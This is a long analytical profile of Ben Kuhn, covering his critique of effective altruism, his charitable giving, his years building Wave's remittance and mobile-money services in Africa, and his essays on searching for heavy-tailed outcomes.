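# Ben Kuhn: from effective altruism blogger to Wave CTO to Anthropic

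## How did Ben Kuhn come to effective altruism, and what did Kuhn find wrong with it?

Ben Kuhn is a software engineer, manager and essayist who has blogged at benkuhn.net since college. He entered Harvard in 2011, studied mathematics and computer science, and helped run the university's effective altruism group. In the summer of 2014 he joined Theorem, a small financial technology startup in San Francisco, to work on machine learning. A year later he moved to Wave, a company that transfers money to and within African countries, where he stayed about eight years and became chief technology officer. He left in early 2023 for Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models.

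Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reason to find the best ways to improve the world. Its members start from the observation that some charities do many times more good per dollar than others, so the choice of charity can matter more than the size of the gift. In the movement's early years, its best-known recommendations came from GiveWell, a nonprofit that looks for the most cost-effective charities. Some members chose "earning to give," taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income. Many also belonged to the "rationality" community around Less Wrong, a web forum whose users study probability and cognitive bias to try to reason better. Less Wrong users also took an early interest in the risks of advanced AI.

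### The route in

Kuhn met the movement's founding argument at 15, when the philosopher Peter Singer spoke at his high school. Singer argues that someone who would wade into a pond to save a drowning child has just as much reason to pay to save a distant one. As Kuhn told Pablo Stafforini in a 2014 interview, Singer recommended giving a share of income that would end world poverty if everyone gave the same. Kuhn and his friends noticed that the utilitarian argument implies giving away everything not needed to survive. Singer clearly didn't live that way, so they wrote him off as a hypocrite, a reaction Kuhn later called "sophomoric". They were right about what the argument implies, but a speaker's failure to live up to a principle doesn't refute it.

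*Efficient Charity: Do Unto Others*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who then wrote as Yvain, changed Kuhn's mind. It led him to GiveWell, and by his last year of school he professed some version of effective altruism without having heard the name. He argued for it in a class publication under the pseudonym Jenny Ross, but his classmates all knew he was the author.

In the spring of his first year at Harvard, Kuhn started going to Less Wrong meetups in Cambridge, Massachusetts. There he met Jeff Kaufman and Julia Wise, a couple known for giving away half their income, and through them he found Harvard High-Impact Philanthropy, the student group that later became Harvard Effective Altruism. Almost everyone else then left the group, and Kuhn became president. By his account, it did little until another student, John Sturm, got it organized. In *Interview with Ben Kuhn about productivity,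 his college experience, job choice*, Kuhn told Alexey Guzey that he had been bad at most of the job, even forgetting to announce talks on Facebook until the day they happened. He had more success sending cold emails to possible speakers, one in ten of which led to a talk and some new members.

### The critique of December 2013

While running the group, Kuhn (2013) wrote *A critique of effective altruism*. He used an exercise proposed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a "hypothetical apostasy", in which people make the strongest arguments they can against their own strongest beliefs. Kuhn credited the movement's members with good principles: altruism, maximization, egalitarianism and consequentialism (judging actions by their results). But he argued that they weren't using these to "acquire correct nontrivial beliefs about how to improve the world".

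Kuhn's main argument distinguishes pretending to try from actually trying. Someone who pretends to try feels social pressure to improve the world, searches memory for something that would do so, and takes the first result. Someone who actually tries compares the options and does the best one. Kuhn offered himself as an example of pretending. He had once planned to improve the world with software that checks informal mathematical proofs, a project that drew on the two things he was best at, programming and higher mathematics. He wrote that running the student group was closer to actually trying, because he did it for the impact even though he was a comparatively bad leader and didn't enjoy it very much. Effective altruists had noticed the difference, but Kuhn thought many were only "pretending to actually try", by finding actions that looked acceptable by the movement's standards and picking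 among them by taste.

In the interview with Stafforini, Kuhn said that people who mainly want to look generous fund projects that look appealing, such as PlayPumps, merry-go-rounds that pump water while children play. PlayPumps attracted celebrity endorsements and a lot of money, though they were expensive, inefficient and prone to break. Effective altruists would never fall for PlayPumps, and Kuhn granted that donors who want to impress an audience so much harder to fool probably do more good per dollar, but they are still giving to impress others.

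This is convincing as an account of a temptation, but applying it to a whole movement requires evidence, and Kuhn had only his impressions of what people around him did with their money and careers. His own examples are shaky too. It is suspicious when a plan suits one's talents, but that is also a good reason to choose the plan, since people get more done at what they're good at. In the same interview, he lists the Harvard group among things he did because they "intuitively seemed like a cool thing to do", which is close to the opposite of what he wrote about the group in the critique. By then he thought the problem was real but "probably not huge in the scheme of things".

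#### Causes, data and four weeks at GiveWell

Kuhn also complained that the movement's favorite causes reflected the available data. Many members gave to GiveWell's three top charities, all of which worked in global health. He wrote that this was because no other field had enough data for GiveWell to say anything very useful, which didn't show that a dollar did the most good in global health. He suggested that causes supported by looser arguments, such as reducing the risk of human extinction, vegetarian advocacy or open borders, might do more good. He also thought donors might do well to wait, because researchers were finding better charities faster than the known ones were running out of uses for money. Donors could meanwhile put the money in a donor-advised fund, which lets people donate now and pick the recipient later.

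Kuhn was right that a search confined to well-measured causes will miss a good one that nobody has measured. But he had misjudged GiveWell, as he learned almost at once while interning there for about four weeks that winter break. Kuhn (2014) reported that GiveWell's apparent caution came less from a bias toward the measurable than from "regressing everything a ton", that is, marking impressive claims down toward the average. GiveWell was already putting about half of its resources into GiveWell Labs, which was looking into nearly the same causes he had accused the movement of neglecting: advocacy, extinction risk, open borders and animal welfare.

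The internship also complicated the other half of his argument. His assignment was to research programs that encourage mothers to feed infants only breast milk. A meta-analysis of observational studies had found that partly breastfed infants were over four times as likely to die in their first six months as exclusively breastfed ones, and that infants who got no breast milk were fourteen times as likely. The Global Burden of Disease study concluded that proper breastfeeding could prevent up to 800,000 deaths a year. Researchers can't ethically forbid mothers to breastfeed, but they can offer counseling and support to randomly chosen mothers, which often almost doubles breastfeeding rates. When Kuhn pooled the deaths recorded in such trials, mortality was higher in the supported groups, and the difference was almost statistically significant.

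He warned that the pooling was rough because many trials had randomized whole clusters of people and he lacked the raw data to correct for this. He also noted that the meta-analysis based its figures for deaths from all causes on only three studies. Even so, an effect that public health experts had treated as enormous did not appear where it should have. If people can be that wrong about well-studied causes, the "heuristic but less rigorous" arguments for the unmeasured ones deserve at least as much suspicion, and the critique included no such scrutiny of them.

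A few months later, he told Stafforini that he had been overconfident and was no longer sure that too much of effective altruists' money was going to global health. He still suspected that people should save more and give later.

#### The donor's edge

Kuhn's sharpest question in the critique was why the Gates Foundation hadn't already funded the Against Malaria Foundation, then GiveWell's top charity, if it was such a bargain. Effective altruists explained their outsized results by saying that most donors give for the warm feeling. But the Gates Foundation had some $60 billion and cared about effectiveness, and the career-advice group 80,000 Hours estimated that its vaccine programs had probably saved over six million lives. In markets, Kuhn wrote, "if you don't know what your edge is, you're the sucker". He also worried that the idea of effective altruism was so new, since people usually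 think of simple, correct ideas soon after they become thinkable. He thought this should have made members uneasy, but they seemed smug.

His suggestion that people might just donate to the Gates Foundation is the weak part. Lives saved per dollar on past vaccines is an average, but a donor needs to know what the *next* dollar would do at a foundation that had not yet spent most of its own money. The question is still a good one, and Kuhn returned to it a few years later. By 2017 Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that had grown out of GiveWell Labs, was funding many of the organizations he might have supported, and Kuhn (2017) asked whether he should accept that his money was mostly interchangeable with theirs. A reader replied that individuals can back a friend's project that is too small for a big funder to notice. Kuhn liked this answer for people with the right social network, but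 he was living in Senegal at the time and didn't think he had one.

#### Rigor, sameness and growth

Of Kuhn's criticisms, the one that holds up best is that effective altruists were rigorous about some decisions and not others. GiveWell would go through a charity's audit spreadsheets house by house, but people who admired this chose their careers, decided whether to give now or later, and split their effort between direct work and recruitment largely on gut feeling. Kuhn attributed some of this to motivated reasoning and gave the example of a would-be poet. The poet may sincerely conclude that spreading effective altruism through poetry is the best use of their talents. Or they may ask the Facebook group for the best utilitarian arguments for becoming a poet, knowing that they are rationalizing. Or they may admit that they couldn't bear to work in finance. The movement's norms didn't rule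 out any of these. Some difference in rigor is reasonable, because nobody can run a randomized trial on their own career. But a career is a far bigger decision than a single donation, so people should still research it carefully.

Kuhn also criticized the movement's membership, which was mostly white, upper-middle-class, from rich countries, and well versed in analytic philosophy, mathematics and computer science. He thought this made people too quick to dismiss, for instance, the complaint that they were imposing a Western idea of the good on those they meant to help. He gave no figures, but the exact proportions hardly matter, since the donors were choosing on behalf of people whose lives most of them knew little about.

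Kuhn was less persuasive about the movement's future. He feared that it would fragment over population ethics, or how to value lives that may or may not come to exist. He compared the movement to communism, which also tried to make the world better through reason and planning, and failed abjectly. The comparison is thin, because communist parties did their damage with state power, while effective altruists had only their own money and time. Growth worried him most, because people who join to follow their friends are slower to change their minds than people persuaded by an argument, so a growing movement gains what he called "epistemic inertia". He already saw this happening in the Facebook group, and warned that unless it was fixed quickly the community would "cease to be useful at all".

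The mechanism is plausible, but the forecast was much too strong. A dedicated effective altruism forum opened within a year, and one of its first posts was by Kuhn, on choosing a career. For years afterward, he kept relying on the community's research to decide where to give.

As a remedy, Kuhn proposed a fifth principle, self-awareness, by which he meant careful thought about the problems of being a successful movement. The principle identifies a gap but doesn't specify who should do what about it. When Stafforini pressed him on how to do this, Kuhn suggested listing blind spots.

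### "Two Stalins" and a better critique

Readers liked *A critique of effective altruism*, but some took that as a sign that it wasn't critical enough. In a comment on the Less Wrong copy, Carl Shulman wrote that it should have given more time to the possibility that the movement would do large net harm. He suggested that effective altruism might draw idealists away from science and policy and into donating to whatever is easy to measure. It might also get population ethics wrong and pursue actively terrible projects, or find extremely important issues and then put the public off them through fanaticism or fumbling. Another commenter called the critique a case of "we need two Stalins", a complaint that only asks for more of what the regime already provides, and added that nothing in it would kill effective altruism even if it were correct.

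Kuhn answered that he had been looking for the best critique rather than the fiercest, and had weighed how bad each problem would be by how plausible it was. But he allowed that he might have leaned toward faults that the movement could fix with a few adjustments. He fully conceded the point about the Stalins, citing the "overwhelmingly favorable response". That response also casts some doubt on one of his own claims. He had called the absence of any substantial criticism from inside the movement "a huge red flag", but within five weeks insiders had applauded his critique and written another.

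Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, wrote the other critique in January 2014. In a comment on December 27, 2021, Kuhn wrote that he didn't think his own critiques had "stood up well" and that Steinhardt had done much better at finding real and lasting problems. Kuhn summarized those problems as too much attention to "tried and true" and default options, overconfident claims with too little background research, and reliance on a small set of tools for judging opportunities, which led people to underrate indirect effects. He now thought his own essay was valuable mostly because it had helped prompt Steinhardt's.

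That is a little harsh on the 2013 essay. The first item on the list is close to Kuhn's complaint that people stop at the first acceptable option, the second to his point about rigor, and the third overlaps with his worry about causes chosen for their data. The list omits the least supported parts of the essay, which were its guesses about motives, its references to communism, and its predictions of decline.

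### Leaving Harvard for Theorem

In July 2014 Kuhn decided not to spend a fourth year on campus. Advanced-placement credits let him take leave and still graduate with the class of 2015. He explained in *Why I left Harvard early* that he could no longer find enough courses that were interesting, relevant to his goals and hard to learn alone, and that a quarter of his course load had met none of these criteria. He also didn't know what his long-term goals were, because he had done little besides academic work and some programming. He was learning faster doing machine learning at Theorem that summer than he had in college. He partly blamed himself for choosing courses and internships badly, and said he would miss his classmates, from whom he had probably learned more than from his professors.

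Years later, Kuhn told Guzey that leaving college early was "clearly great ex post", because it put him on the path to Wave. He added that it might not have been right if he had been better at using college.

### Does donation matching work?

Effective altruists argued more about where to give than about how to raise money. By the start of 2015, many of their fundraisers offered to match donations, and some tripled or quadrupled every dollar. In *Does donation matching work?*, Kuhn (2015) consulted the academic literature to see whether matching had any effect, the kind of research the critique had accused the movement of skipping.

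The number that matters is average revenue, meaning the money a charity receives per person it asks, leaving out the match itself. It breaks into two parts:

average revenue = probability of donating × average size of a donation

If 100 people get a letter and ten of them send $10, average revenue is $1 per letter. A match could raise that average by getting more people to give or by making gifts larger. Kuhn found seven field experiments and judged that only two were free of significant concerns. For the first, *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (2007), Karlan and List mailed over 50,000 past donors to a liberal political nonprofit. By Kuhn's calculation, a match made people 22 percent more likely to give (interval 7 to 39 percent) and left the size of gifts about the same. The gain was 53 percent in states that had voted Republican in 2004 and indistinguishable from zero in the others.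 For the second, Catherine Eckel and Philip Grossman wrote to 15,000 prospective donors to a Lutheran charity in Minnesota. No more people gave, but the gifts were 42 percent larger. Combining the changes in giving rate and gift size gives about 17 percent more revenue in the first experiment and about 40 percent in the second.

Kuhn settled on an effect of around 20 percent, "with high uncertainty". That figure is his judgment, not a pooled estimate, and he searched only the first three pages of Google Scholar results. The evidence against a much larger effect is firmer. Before reading the studies, he would have guessed that a match roughly doubles donations, but the two sound experiments were large enough to rule that out. Karlan and List also found that offering $2 or $3 for each dollar donated did no better than offering $1. Kuhn advised donors never to match above one to one, and to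 spend what they saved on more matches or, better, on testing other ways to raise money.

In April 2015 Kuhn sold half of the review's impact to Paul Christiano and Katja Grace, two researchers in the same community who were trying out what they called certificates of impact. A funder normally pays before the work is done and bears the risk that it comes to nothing. Kuhn explained that with certificates the funder pays afterward, so whoever does the work bears the risk. He named the lowest sum for which he would undo the post's effects, and an auction set the price in a way that gave him no reason to exaggerate. Readers were to give him credit for only half of the good the post did. He admitted that with just two buyers there was probably some free money available. Christiano and Grace estimated that they had paid almost twice what it would have cost to do the same amount of good through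 GiveWell's top charities.

### Giving half

Kuhn also keeps a public log of his donations to help make giving normal. He joined Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10 percent of their income to charity, but he aimed for 50 percent, following the example of Kaufman and Wise. Kaufman, who blogs as jefftk (2017), wrote in *2017 Donations* that he planned to continue at that level. Kuhn missed the target in 2016, when he spent much of his cash on exercising his Wave stock options early, and met it in 2017 and 2018.

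In both years he meant to put 80 percent of the money into a donor-advised fund, 18 percent into GiveWell's top charities and 2 percent into GiveWell's running costs. (An arithmetic error made the 2017 split nearer 77, 21 and 2, and he posted a correction.) The large undecided share fits the critique's advice to wait, but Kuhn's stated reasons were that he thought most of his impact came from his job and wanted to keep his attention on it. A year later Kuhn (2018) called the same choice "boring/wimpy" and said that after a year in Senegal he had lost touch with the effective altruism community and its latest ideas about where to give.

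The GiveWell share is harder to reconcile with his 2013 critique, which called it perverse to set an example by donating to something other than the best option one knows of. In 2017 he said that he gave a fifth of his donations to GiveWell partly because it made his giving easier to explain to others, and he wondered whether to continue, since he no longer did much explaining. He gave GiveWell the same share in 2018.

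## What did Kuhn do at Wave, and how strong was the case for working there?

Kuhn left most of his donations undecided because he thought he did more good through his job. He had joined Wave when it was an app for sending money to East Africa. By 2021 it also ran a payment service that, by his account, most adults in Senegal used every month.

### How the money moves

A remittance is money that a migrant sends to people in their home country. Wave's first app, later called Sendwave, let someone in the United States pay in dollars, and the company credited local currency to an account tied to the recipient's phone number. Remittance companies can charge a fee, offer a worse exchange rate than they get themselves, or both, and recipients may also pay to withdraw the money as cash.

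In Kenya those accounts belonged to M-Pesa, a mobile-money service launched in 2007 and run by the phone company Safaricom. Mobile money needs no bank. A customer hands cash to an agent, usually a small shopkeeper, who adds the same amount to the customer's phone balance. The customer can then send money to another phone number, and the recipient collects cash from a nearby agent. Fortune (2016) reported that M-Pesa had 110,000 agents and that its small fees brought in about a quarter of Safaricom's revenue.

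When Wave built its own mobile-money system in Senegal, it made deposits and withdrawals free and charged a flat 1 percent of each transfer, so sending 10,000 CFA francs cost 100 francs.

### Choosing Wave over Theorem

When Kuhn moved to Wave in 2015, its app served Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania. He wrote in *Status update* that he had become less excited about earning to give. Plenty of people were already doing it and more were about to start, so he expected effective altruism to have less need for money and more need for people who could create new giving opportunities. He had chosen earning to give partly because he saw few jobs where a programmer could help people directly. He thought most technology companies that claimed to do so were making small improvements for well-off Americans, but Wave looked like an exception.

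He also worried about the pay. Seven years later, in *Be less scared of overconfidence*, Kuhn described how he had compared the two offers. Both startups paid mostly in shares, so he multiplied each company's valuation by venture capitalists by the fraction he would own. By this measure, Theorem's offer was worth more. Wave's shares turned out to be worth far more, and though he had picked Wave for other reasons, he wondered whether he could have predicted this.

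Kuhn decided he had trusted the investors too much. They had settled on their valuations after a couple of one-hour meetings. He had worked at Theorem for a year, had spent more time with Wave's founders in his interviews than the investors had, and knew someone who had been at Wave for nine months.

From this Kuhn drew a lesson about "low-info heuristics," rules like "markets are efficient" or "experts are usually right" that people can apply without knowing anything about the case. These rules suit someone with little time or knowledge, but he saw people use them even in situations they knew well. The theory of efficient markets, for example, assumes that trading is cheap and that anyone who thinks a price is too high can bet against it, but neither is true of startups. He also argued that underconfidence is harder to notice than overconfidence, because overconfident people fail in public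 while underconfident people never learn what they missed. The best jobs are far better than typical ones (he thought Wave was probably ten times better for him than staying where he was), and a rule about typical jobs can't help anyone find them.

To show that strong evidence is common, Kuhn borrowed an example from the writer Mark Xu. The odds that a stranger has that name are perhaps one in a million, but once he introduces himself, a listener would bet at 20 to 1 that the same name is on his driver's license. The introduction has changed the odds by a factor of 20 million. The arithmetic is right, but people seldom lie about their names, while the founders of startups that fail also seem determined and clever, so impressions of a founder are weaker evidence.

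One reader objected that the essay showed survivorship bias, which seems fair. Kuhn reconstructed what he *might* have thought in 2015 and had no forecast from the time to check it against. Nearly all startup employees know things about their company that its investors don't, and most startups fail anyway. Another reader wrote that after enough failed bets a person can no longer trust their own judgment. The essay still supports a narrower but useful conclusion, that an investor's valuation is weak evidence about a young company and that someone choosing between two jobs can often learn more than the investor did.

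### Ethiopia, then Senegal

Kuhn was Wave's second engineer and did everything from product work to accounting. The remittance business grew quickly. By November 2019 it was by far the biggest remitter to Kenya and Ghana and had saved its users and recipients over $100 million, according to Kuhn's *Why and how to start a for-profit company serving emerging markets* (2019). But Wave expected to do much more good by building mobile money within Africa.

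Wave's first attempt, in Ethiopia, failed, and the company laid off at least one employee who had joined to work on it. Kuhn's essay describes the consequences of overconfidence as wasted effort and some laughter, but when a startup's bet fails, people who didn't make the decision can lose their jobs.

Wave did much better in Senegal. The company split into a remittance business, named Sendwave, and a mobile-money business, which kept the name Wave. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on Wave dates the mobile-money company to 2018. By October 2020 it had over a million users in Senegal, had launched in Côte d'Ivoire and employed about 400 people, about 300 of them in the Senegal office. These figures come from *We're Lincoln Quirk and Ben Kuhn from Wave, AMA!*, a question-and-answer session with Kuhn and Wave's co-founder Lincoln Quirk. Kuhn was chief technology officer by then.

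In 2021 Wave raised $200 million from Sequoia, Stripe, Founders Fund and Ribbit at a valuation of $1.7 billion. By February 2022 it was the largest mobile-money provider in Senegal. NextBillion's *Francophone Africa's First Unicorn is Disrupting the Region's Mobile Money Market* describes an agent, Ousmane Fall, who offered only Wave, though posters for rival services still hung outside the shipping container where he worked.

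### Eighty-nine characters

In May 2020 Kuhn gave a talk on making an app work in rural Ethiopia, where mobile data fails most of the time. The abstract, in !!Con's *Speakers* (2020), starts with an ordinary Android app and then describes older and odder ways to reach a server.

Ordinary apps use HTTP, the protocol of the web, which needs a data connection and some back-and-forth before any content is sent. Encrypting the connection with SSL adds more back-and-forth. UDP skips the setup and sends packets immediately, though they may not arrive. SMS (text messaging) and USSD, the system behind the short codes people dial to check their phone credit, don't need mobile data. USSD works on every phone, as All Things Distributed's *What is USSD (and who cares)?* (2025) points out, but its messages must be very short.

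Kuhn ended up with a whole network request in fewer than 89 characters, each of them a digit or the letter N. That makes eleven symbols, hence base 11. Ordinary numbers use ten symbols, and each place is worth ten times the one to its right. In base 11 each place is worth eleven times as much. If N stands for ten, the number 131 becomes 10N, because

131 = (1 × 121) + (0 × 11) + 10

Any computer message can be read as one very large number, so a phone can write it out this way and a server can turn it back. Each character carries log₂ 11, or about 3.46, bits of information, so 88 of them hold

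88 × 3.46 ≈ 304 bits = 38 bytes

Digits alone would hold 36 bytes and the N adds two more, compared with 140 bytes in a standard text message. Thirty-eight bytes is enough for a phone number, an amount and a security code, but the engineers would have had to justify every field.

### From writing code to managing

Kuhn told Guzey that he had never expected to become a manager. A programmer learns within hours or days whether something works, but a manager may wait months. At first he felt that he was "flailing around" with no idea whether anything he did was useful. He got better at judging this once he had seen how some early decisions turned out. He was less happy from day to day than when he wrote code, but more satisfied with his life because he was building the team that built the product.

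Kuhn found giving feedback hardest. He was quick to decipher error messages and used to get briefly annoyed when colleagues weren't. He learned to save criticism for what mattered most and to praise people, since someone who hears only about mistakes gets a biased sample of what their manager thinks. Wave looked for skilled people with little ego, so in performance reviews he often had to tell them to be more confident.

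Some of Wave's practices in the United States didn't carry over to Senegal. Any US employee could look up anyone else's salary, but Wave gave this up in Senegal after it caused too much conflict. Kuhn partly blamed the company for not putting enough work into the salary scale. He also noticed that Senegalese colleagues were less comfortable contradicting a superior, and that some would answer a yes-or-no question with "Yes" and then explain why the answer was no.

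### Why a company?

Kuhn's 2019 essay on emerging markets argues that Wave was a good bet before anyone knew how it would turn out. He reasoned that new companies usually create much more value for society than their owners capture, that five dollars of value means more to someone who earns five dollars a day, and that fewer skilled founders compete for opportunities in poor countries. Kuhn thought a great product required both perfectionism, learned in places like Silicon Valley, and a close knowledge of its users, gained by living among them, and that hardly anyone had both. He recommended that more altruists with work experience in the developed world move to a developing country, learn its problems and how startups are run, and start a company there.

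His best example is how Wave helped its agents keep enough cash on hand. With most African mobile-money systems, a customer making a large withdrawal might wait hours or days for the agent to find the money. Wave began predicting how much each agent would need and helping them stock it. Traders flocked to Wave because they could often turn over their stock twice as fast.

Brian Tan, a product designer at a startup in the Philippines, replied that a foreigner's company was likely to fail and that few startups reach the very poorest, who may not even have a phone signal. He suggested that an altruist might do more by founding a company at home and donating the profits. Kuhn answered that a company can sell basic things too, and that many of Wave's customers had no smartphone and couldn't read. Kuhn's answer shows that Wave reached some poor people, but not that it reached the poorest or did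 more for them than a donation would.

In the 2020 session, another reader suggested that if markets work well, somebody has already taken the ideas that are both good and profitable, leaving altruists only the unprofitable ones. Kuhn replied that M-Pesa had obviously been an amazing business since about 2012, yet nobody had copied it as successfully in another country. His reply is a strong answer about mobile money but weaker support for the next founder's idea, and his evidence for the general strategy was mainly one company, whose first try at mobile money had failed.

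### *Why Nations Fail* and the standard of proof

While living in Senegal, Kuhn wrote a long essay on *Why Nations Fail*, by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. *Why Nations Fail* argues that countries stay poor when a small elite can seize whatever other people produce, because then nobody has a reason to become more productive, and that growth lasts where power is spread widely enough for people to resist. If that is right, Kuhn argued, altruists who care about poverty should focus less on scaling up programs tested in randomized trials and more on changing institutions. He suggested funding independent investigative journalism in Senegal, but admitted that he was relying on a couple of hours of conversation with coworkers and that the funding might even make things worse.

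A reader named Nir objected that health and education also build better institutions, and that foreigners who pay for critical journalism make powerful enemies. Kuhn accepted that risk, but he doubted that programs chosen because they are easy to measure would also happen to be the best for institutions.

He was much more critical of the economists' statistics. There are only about 200 countries, and institutions and growth affect each other. Researchers try to isolate the effect of institutions with instrumental variables, outside events that affect growth only by changing institutions. Kuhn thought that condition was impossible to check and put "almost zero weight" on the results. He still found the theory compelling, and thought detailed case studies might support it better.

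Wave fits neither camp, since it was neither a charity backed by trials nor an attempt to reform the state. But the case for its impact relied heavily on one statistical study, which deserves the same scrutiny.

### What happened in Kenya

Economists Tavneet Suri and William Jack surveyed Kenyan households between 2008 and 2014, as the Cato Institute's *Cashing Out Poverty* recounts. In a 2016 paper in *Science*, they estimated that M-Pesa had lifted 194,000 households, about 2 percent of Kenyan households, out of poverty. Kuhn's figure of "almost a million people" is based on about five people per household.

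The researchers compared households by how many agents had opened nearby, because richer people might sign up first, which would skew a comparison of users with non-users. ITIF (2018), a technology policy institute, reports that household consumption later rose significantly where access grew more between 2008 and 2010. The study also found that 185,000 women had moved into business and retail. Suri explained in *Mobile money access lifted two percent of Kenyan households out of poverty* (2016) that a phone account lets a woman keep savings apart from cash that the whole household spends.

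This is better evidence than the cross-country studies that Kuhn dismissed, because it follows individual households over several years. But it still relies on a similar assumption, that agents didn't open where business was already about to improve. Agents are shopkeepers, so they may have done exactly that, in which case some of the gain would have come without M-Pesa. Following the same households controls for fixed differences between places, but not for differences in their economic trends.

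Kuhn thought Wave had "a strong chance" of doing the same for the rest of sub-Saharan Africa. Suri was more careful, and she and Jack planned to study Uganda, Tanzania and Pakistan to find out whether the effect was unique to Kenya.

### Does the result carry over to Senegal?

Even if it isn't, the evidence from Kenya is about the *arrival* of mobile money, and Senegal already had Orange Money, run by the phone company Orange. Wave might do what M-Pesa did in Kenya for people who had never used mobile money, and there were many of them, since Orange had signed up only about a quarter of its own phone customers. People who switched from Orange got lower fees and more reliable cash. Those are worth having, but Suri and Jack didn't measure their effects, and M-Pesa had its effect while charging fees. A new Wave agent also doesn't necessarily bring cash any closer. Fall's container, for example,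 had housed other services before Wave pushed them out.

In a 2021 post on the Wave blog, Kuhn offered some evidence that people benefited from switching. When Wave launched in Senegal, the largest existing system would have charged three to five times as much as Wave for an average transfer. Kuhn calculated that users were saving over $200 million a year, around 1 percent of Senegal's GDP. With Wave's fee at 1 percent, users would save $2 to $4 on every $100 sent, so the total implies $5 to $10 billion in transfers a year, which is plausible for a service used by most adults.

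But the figure probably overstates what users gained. Some transfers happened only because the fee was low, and the people who made them gained less than the full difference in price. Kuhn also mistakenly described the savings as "noticeably increasing an entire country's GDP." A lower fee leaves more money with customers and less with the phone company, and GDP rises only if people then produce more. On the other hand, the figure leaves out people who never used Wave but paid less because of it. Kuhn noted that competitors had cut their prices, and Today Africa puts the cuts at 80 percent.

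The post also describes Modou, a fish trader who, according to a footnote, is a composite of several users. He used to wait until the next morning for his agent to find cash. With Wave he could buy fish every 24 hours instead of every 48, and so "immediately double his business." Faster cash does let a trader do more with the same savings, but the traders in a port can't all double their purchases unless there are twice as many fish.

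When he left in 2023, Kuhn wrote in *Leaving Wave, joining Anthropic* that in one market Wave moved "over 70% of GDP." He didn't name the market, but it was probably Senegal. The figure compares the money passing through Wave with the value of everything the country produces in a year, so it reflects how widely people used Wave but doesn't measure how much richer Wave made them. Kuhn pointed out that it can go well above 100 percent because gifts, for example, count as transfers but not as GDP. The same money can also count more than once. If a wholesaler pays a trader $100 for fish and the trader pays the fishermen $80 of it, Wave has moved $180, though the fish added at most $100 to GDP.

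### One more engineer

These totals don't measure how much good one more employee would do. Working at Wave could also mean donating less. Jeff Kaufman, the donor whose example Kuhn followed in giving half, left Google for Wave's mobile-money project at about half the pay, not counting stock options. He wrote that he expected his yearly donations to fall from about $150,000 to $50,000, so for the move to do more good overall, his work had to be worth more than the $100,000 that charities would lose.

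Dividing $200 million by 400 employees gives $500,000 each, and even with twice the staff it would be $250,000. But this is an average, which doesn't measure what one more employee adds. Kuhn's old suggestion of donating to the Gates Foundation because of its past successes had the same flaw. If Wave could have hired someone nearly as good, a recruit added only the difference between the two. A dollar saved by a typical Wave customer may also do less good than a dollar given to one of GiveWell's top charities.

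The case was strongest for someone in Kuhn's position. A second engineer can affect whether a company survives, and few programmers of his ability were looking for work on payments in East Africa. Joining was also riskiest for him, because Wave had no mobile-money system in 2015 and the first one it built would fail.

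## What do Kuhn's best-known essays argue?

Kuhn blogged less after he joined Wave, but he wrote most of his best-known essays there and took many of their examples from the company. He features thirteen essays on the front page of benkuhn.net. More than half give advice about work and judgment, and a few are about statistics, lighting or how plants arrange their leaves.

### Searching for outliers

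Kuhn wrote about 150 posts between September 2013 and his move to Wave. Two reached the front page of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. The programmer Dan Luu became a reader through the second and started submitting Kuhn's posts there, and about five more did well. Kuhn called the other 95 percent "completely forgettable". In *Searching for outliers*, Kuhn (2022) argued that most important things in life, including jobs, employees, startups and charitable projects, follow the same pattern.

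Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. As a rule of thumb, the top few percent of results are many times better than the typical one. By Kuhn's figures, the median person in the world lives on $2,500 a year and the top 1 percent on $45,000, 18 times as much. Height is light-tailed, since even the tallest people are only a few feet above average. Light tails usually arise when many independent influences add up, and heavy tails when influences multiply or early success makes later success more likely. For example, the value of a health program depends on how bad the disease is, how much the program helps and how many people each dollar reaches, so if all three are twice as high, the program does eight times as much good.

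His most striking figures are for Y Combinator, which invests in very young startups. In November 2021 its 3,200 companies were worth $575 billion, and five of them made up about 65 percent of that. The rest averaged around $60 million, which Kuhn put at about 1 percent of the value of a top-five company. The top five averaged $74 billion, so the correct figure is under 0.1 percent, and his tenfold error made his case look weaker than it is.

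#### Why more samples help

Kuhn's main advice is to draw many samples. He doesn't work out how much this helps, but an example that isn't from his essay can illustrate it. If heights follow a bell curve with a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm, the tallest of 10 random people will be about 185 cm on average, and the tallest of 100 will be about 195 cm, or about 5 percent taller.

Now suppose the value of a job follows a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and an exponent of 2, which means that

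chance that a job is worth more than x = 1/x²

The average job is worth 2. The best of 10 is worth about 5.7 on average and the best of 100 about 17.7, so searching through 100 jobs instead of 10 roughly triples the result. But rare, extremely valuable jobs raise these averages a lot, and about half of all searches through 100 jobs find nothing worth more than 12.

#### Filters, bars and failures

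Kuhn also advises people to filter for "maybe amazing," not "probably good." Y Combinator's partners thought Airbnb's idea was terrible but funded the company because its founders seemed so determined. Many companies do the opposite by letting any interviewer veto a candidate, which favors people with no obvious weaknesses. Kuhn considered Drew Durbin, Wave's chief executive, by far the strongest leader he had worked with, but thought Durbin could easily have failed such interviews because some people found him hard to understand.

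In the comments on Less Wrong, the reader hold_my_fish explained this statistically, saying that both filters favor a high average but "maybe amazing" also favors high variance. Another reader, adamk, asked which measures would distinguish a one-in-a-thousand candidate from a merely strong one. The essay doesn't have much of an answer. Kuhn chose Airbnb and Durbin knowing how well they had turned out, and he has no count of the odd-looking candidates who turned out badly. He does quote the investor Paul Graham's warning that most ideas that seem bad are bad.

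A searcher also needs to know how good a result can get. Kuhn thought his job at Theorem was great because he had never seen a better one. He suggests asking experienced people what their best hires or jobs looked like early on. Even with a good process, most samples will fail, which wears people down. When Kuhn first ran engineering interviews at Wave, he got so tired of rejecting everyone that he set the bar too low. He raised it once the process had produced some excellent hires.

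#### When the advice fails

Each sample takes time and money, so how selective to be depends on how much it takes. In the Pareto example, someone whose best find so far is worth x gains 1/x on average from looking at one more job. If the time and money spent on each look are worth 0.1, the searcher should keep going until a job worth 10 turns up, which takes 100 tries on average. If they are worth 0.5, the searcher should settle for a job worth 2, which takes about four tries. Kuhn's advice to reject more early candidates is therefore much better for a programmer with recruiters calling every week than for someone in a small town with two employers. A reader named Cedar added that working on an existing relationship can also have heavy-tailed outcomes, which weakens the case for looking further.

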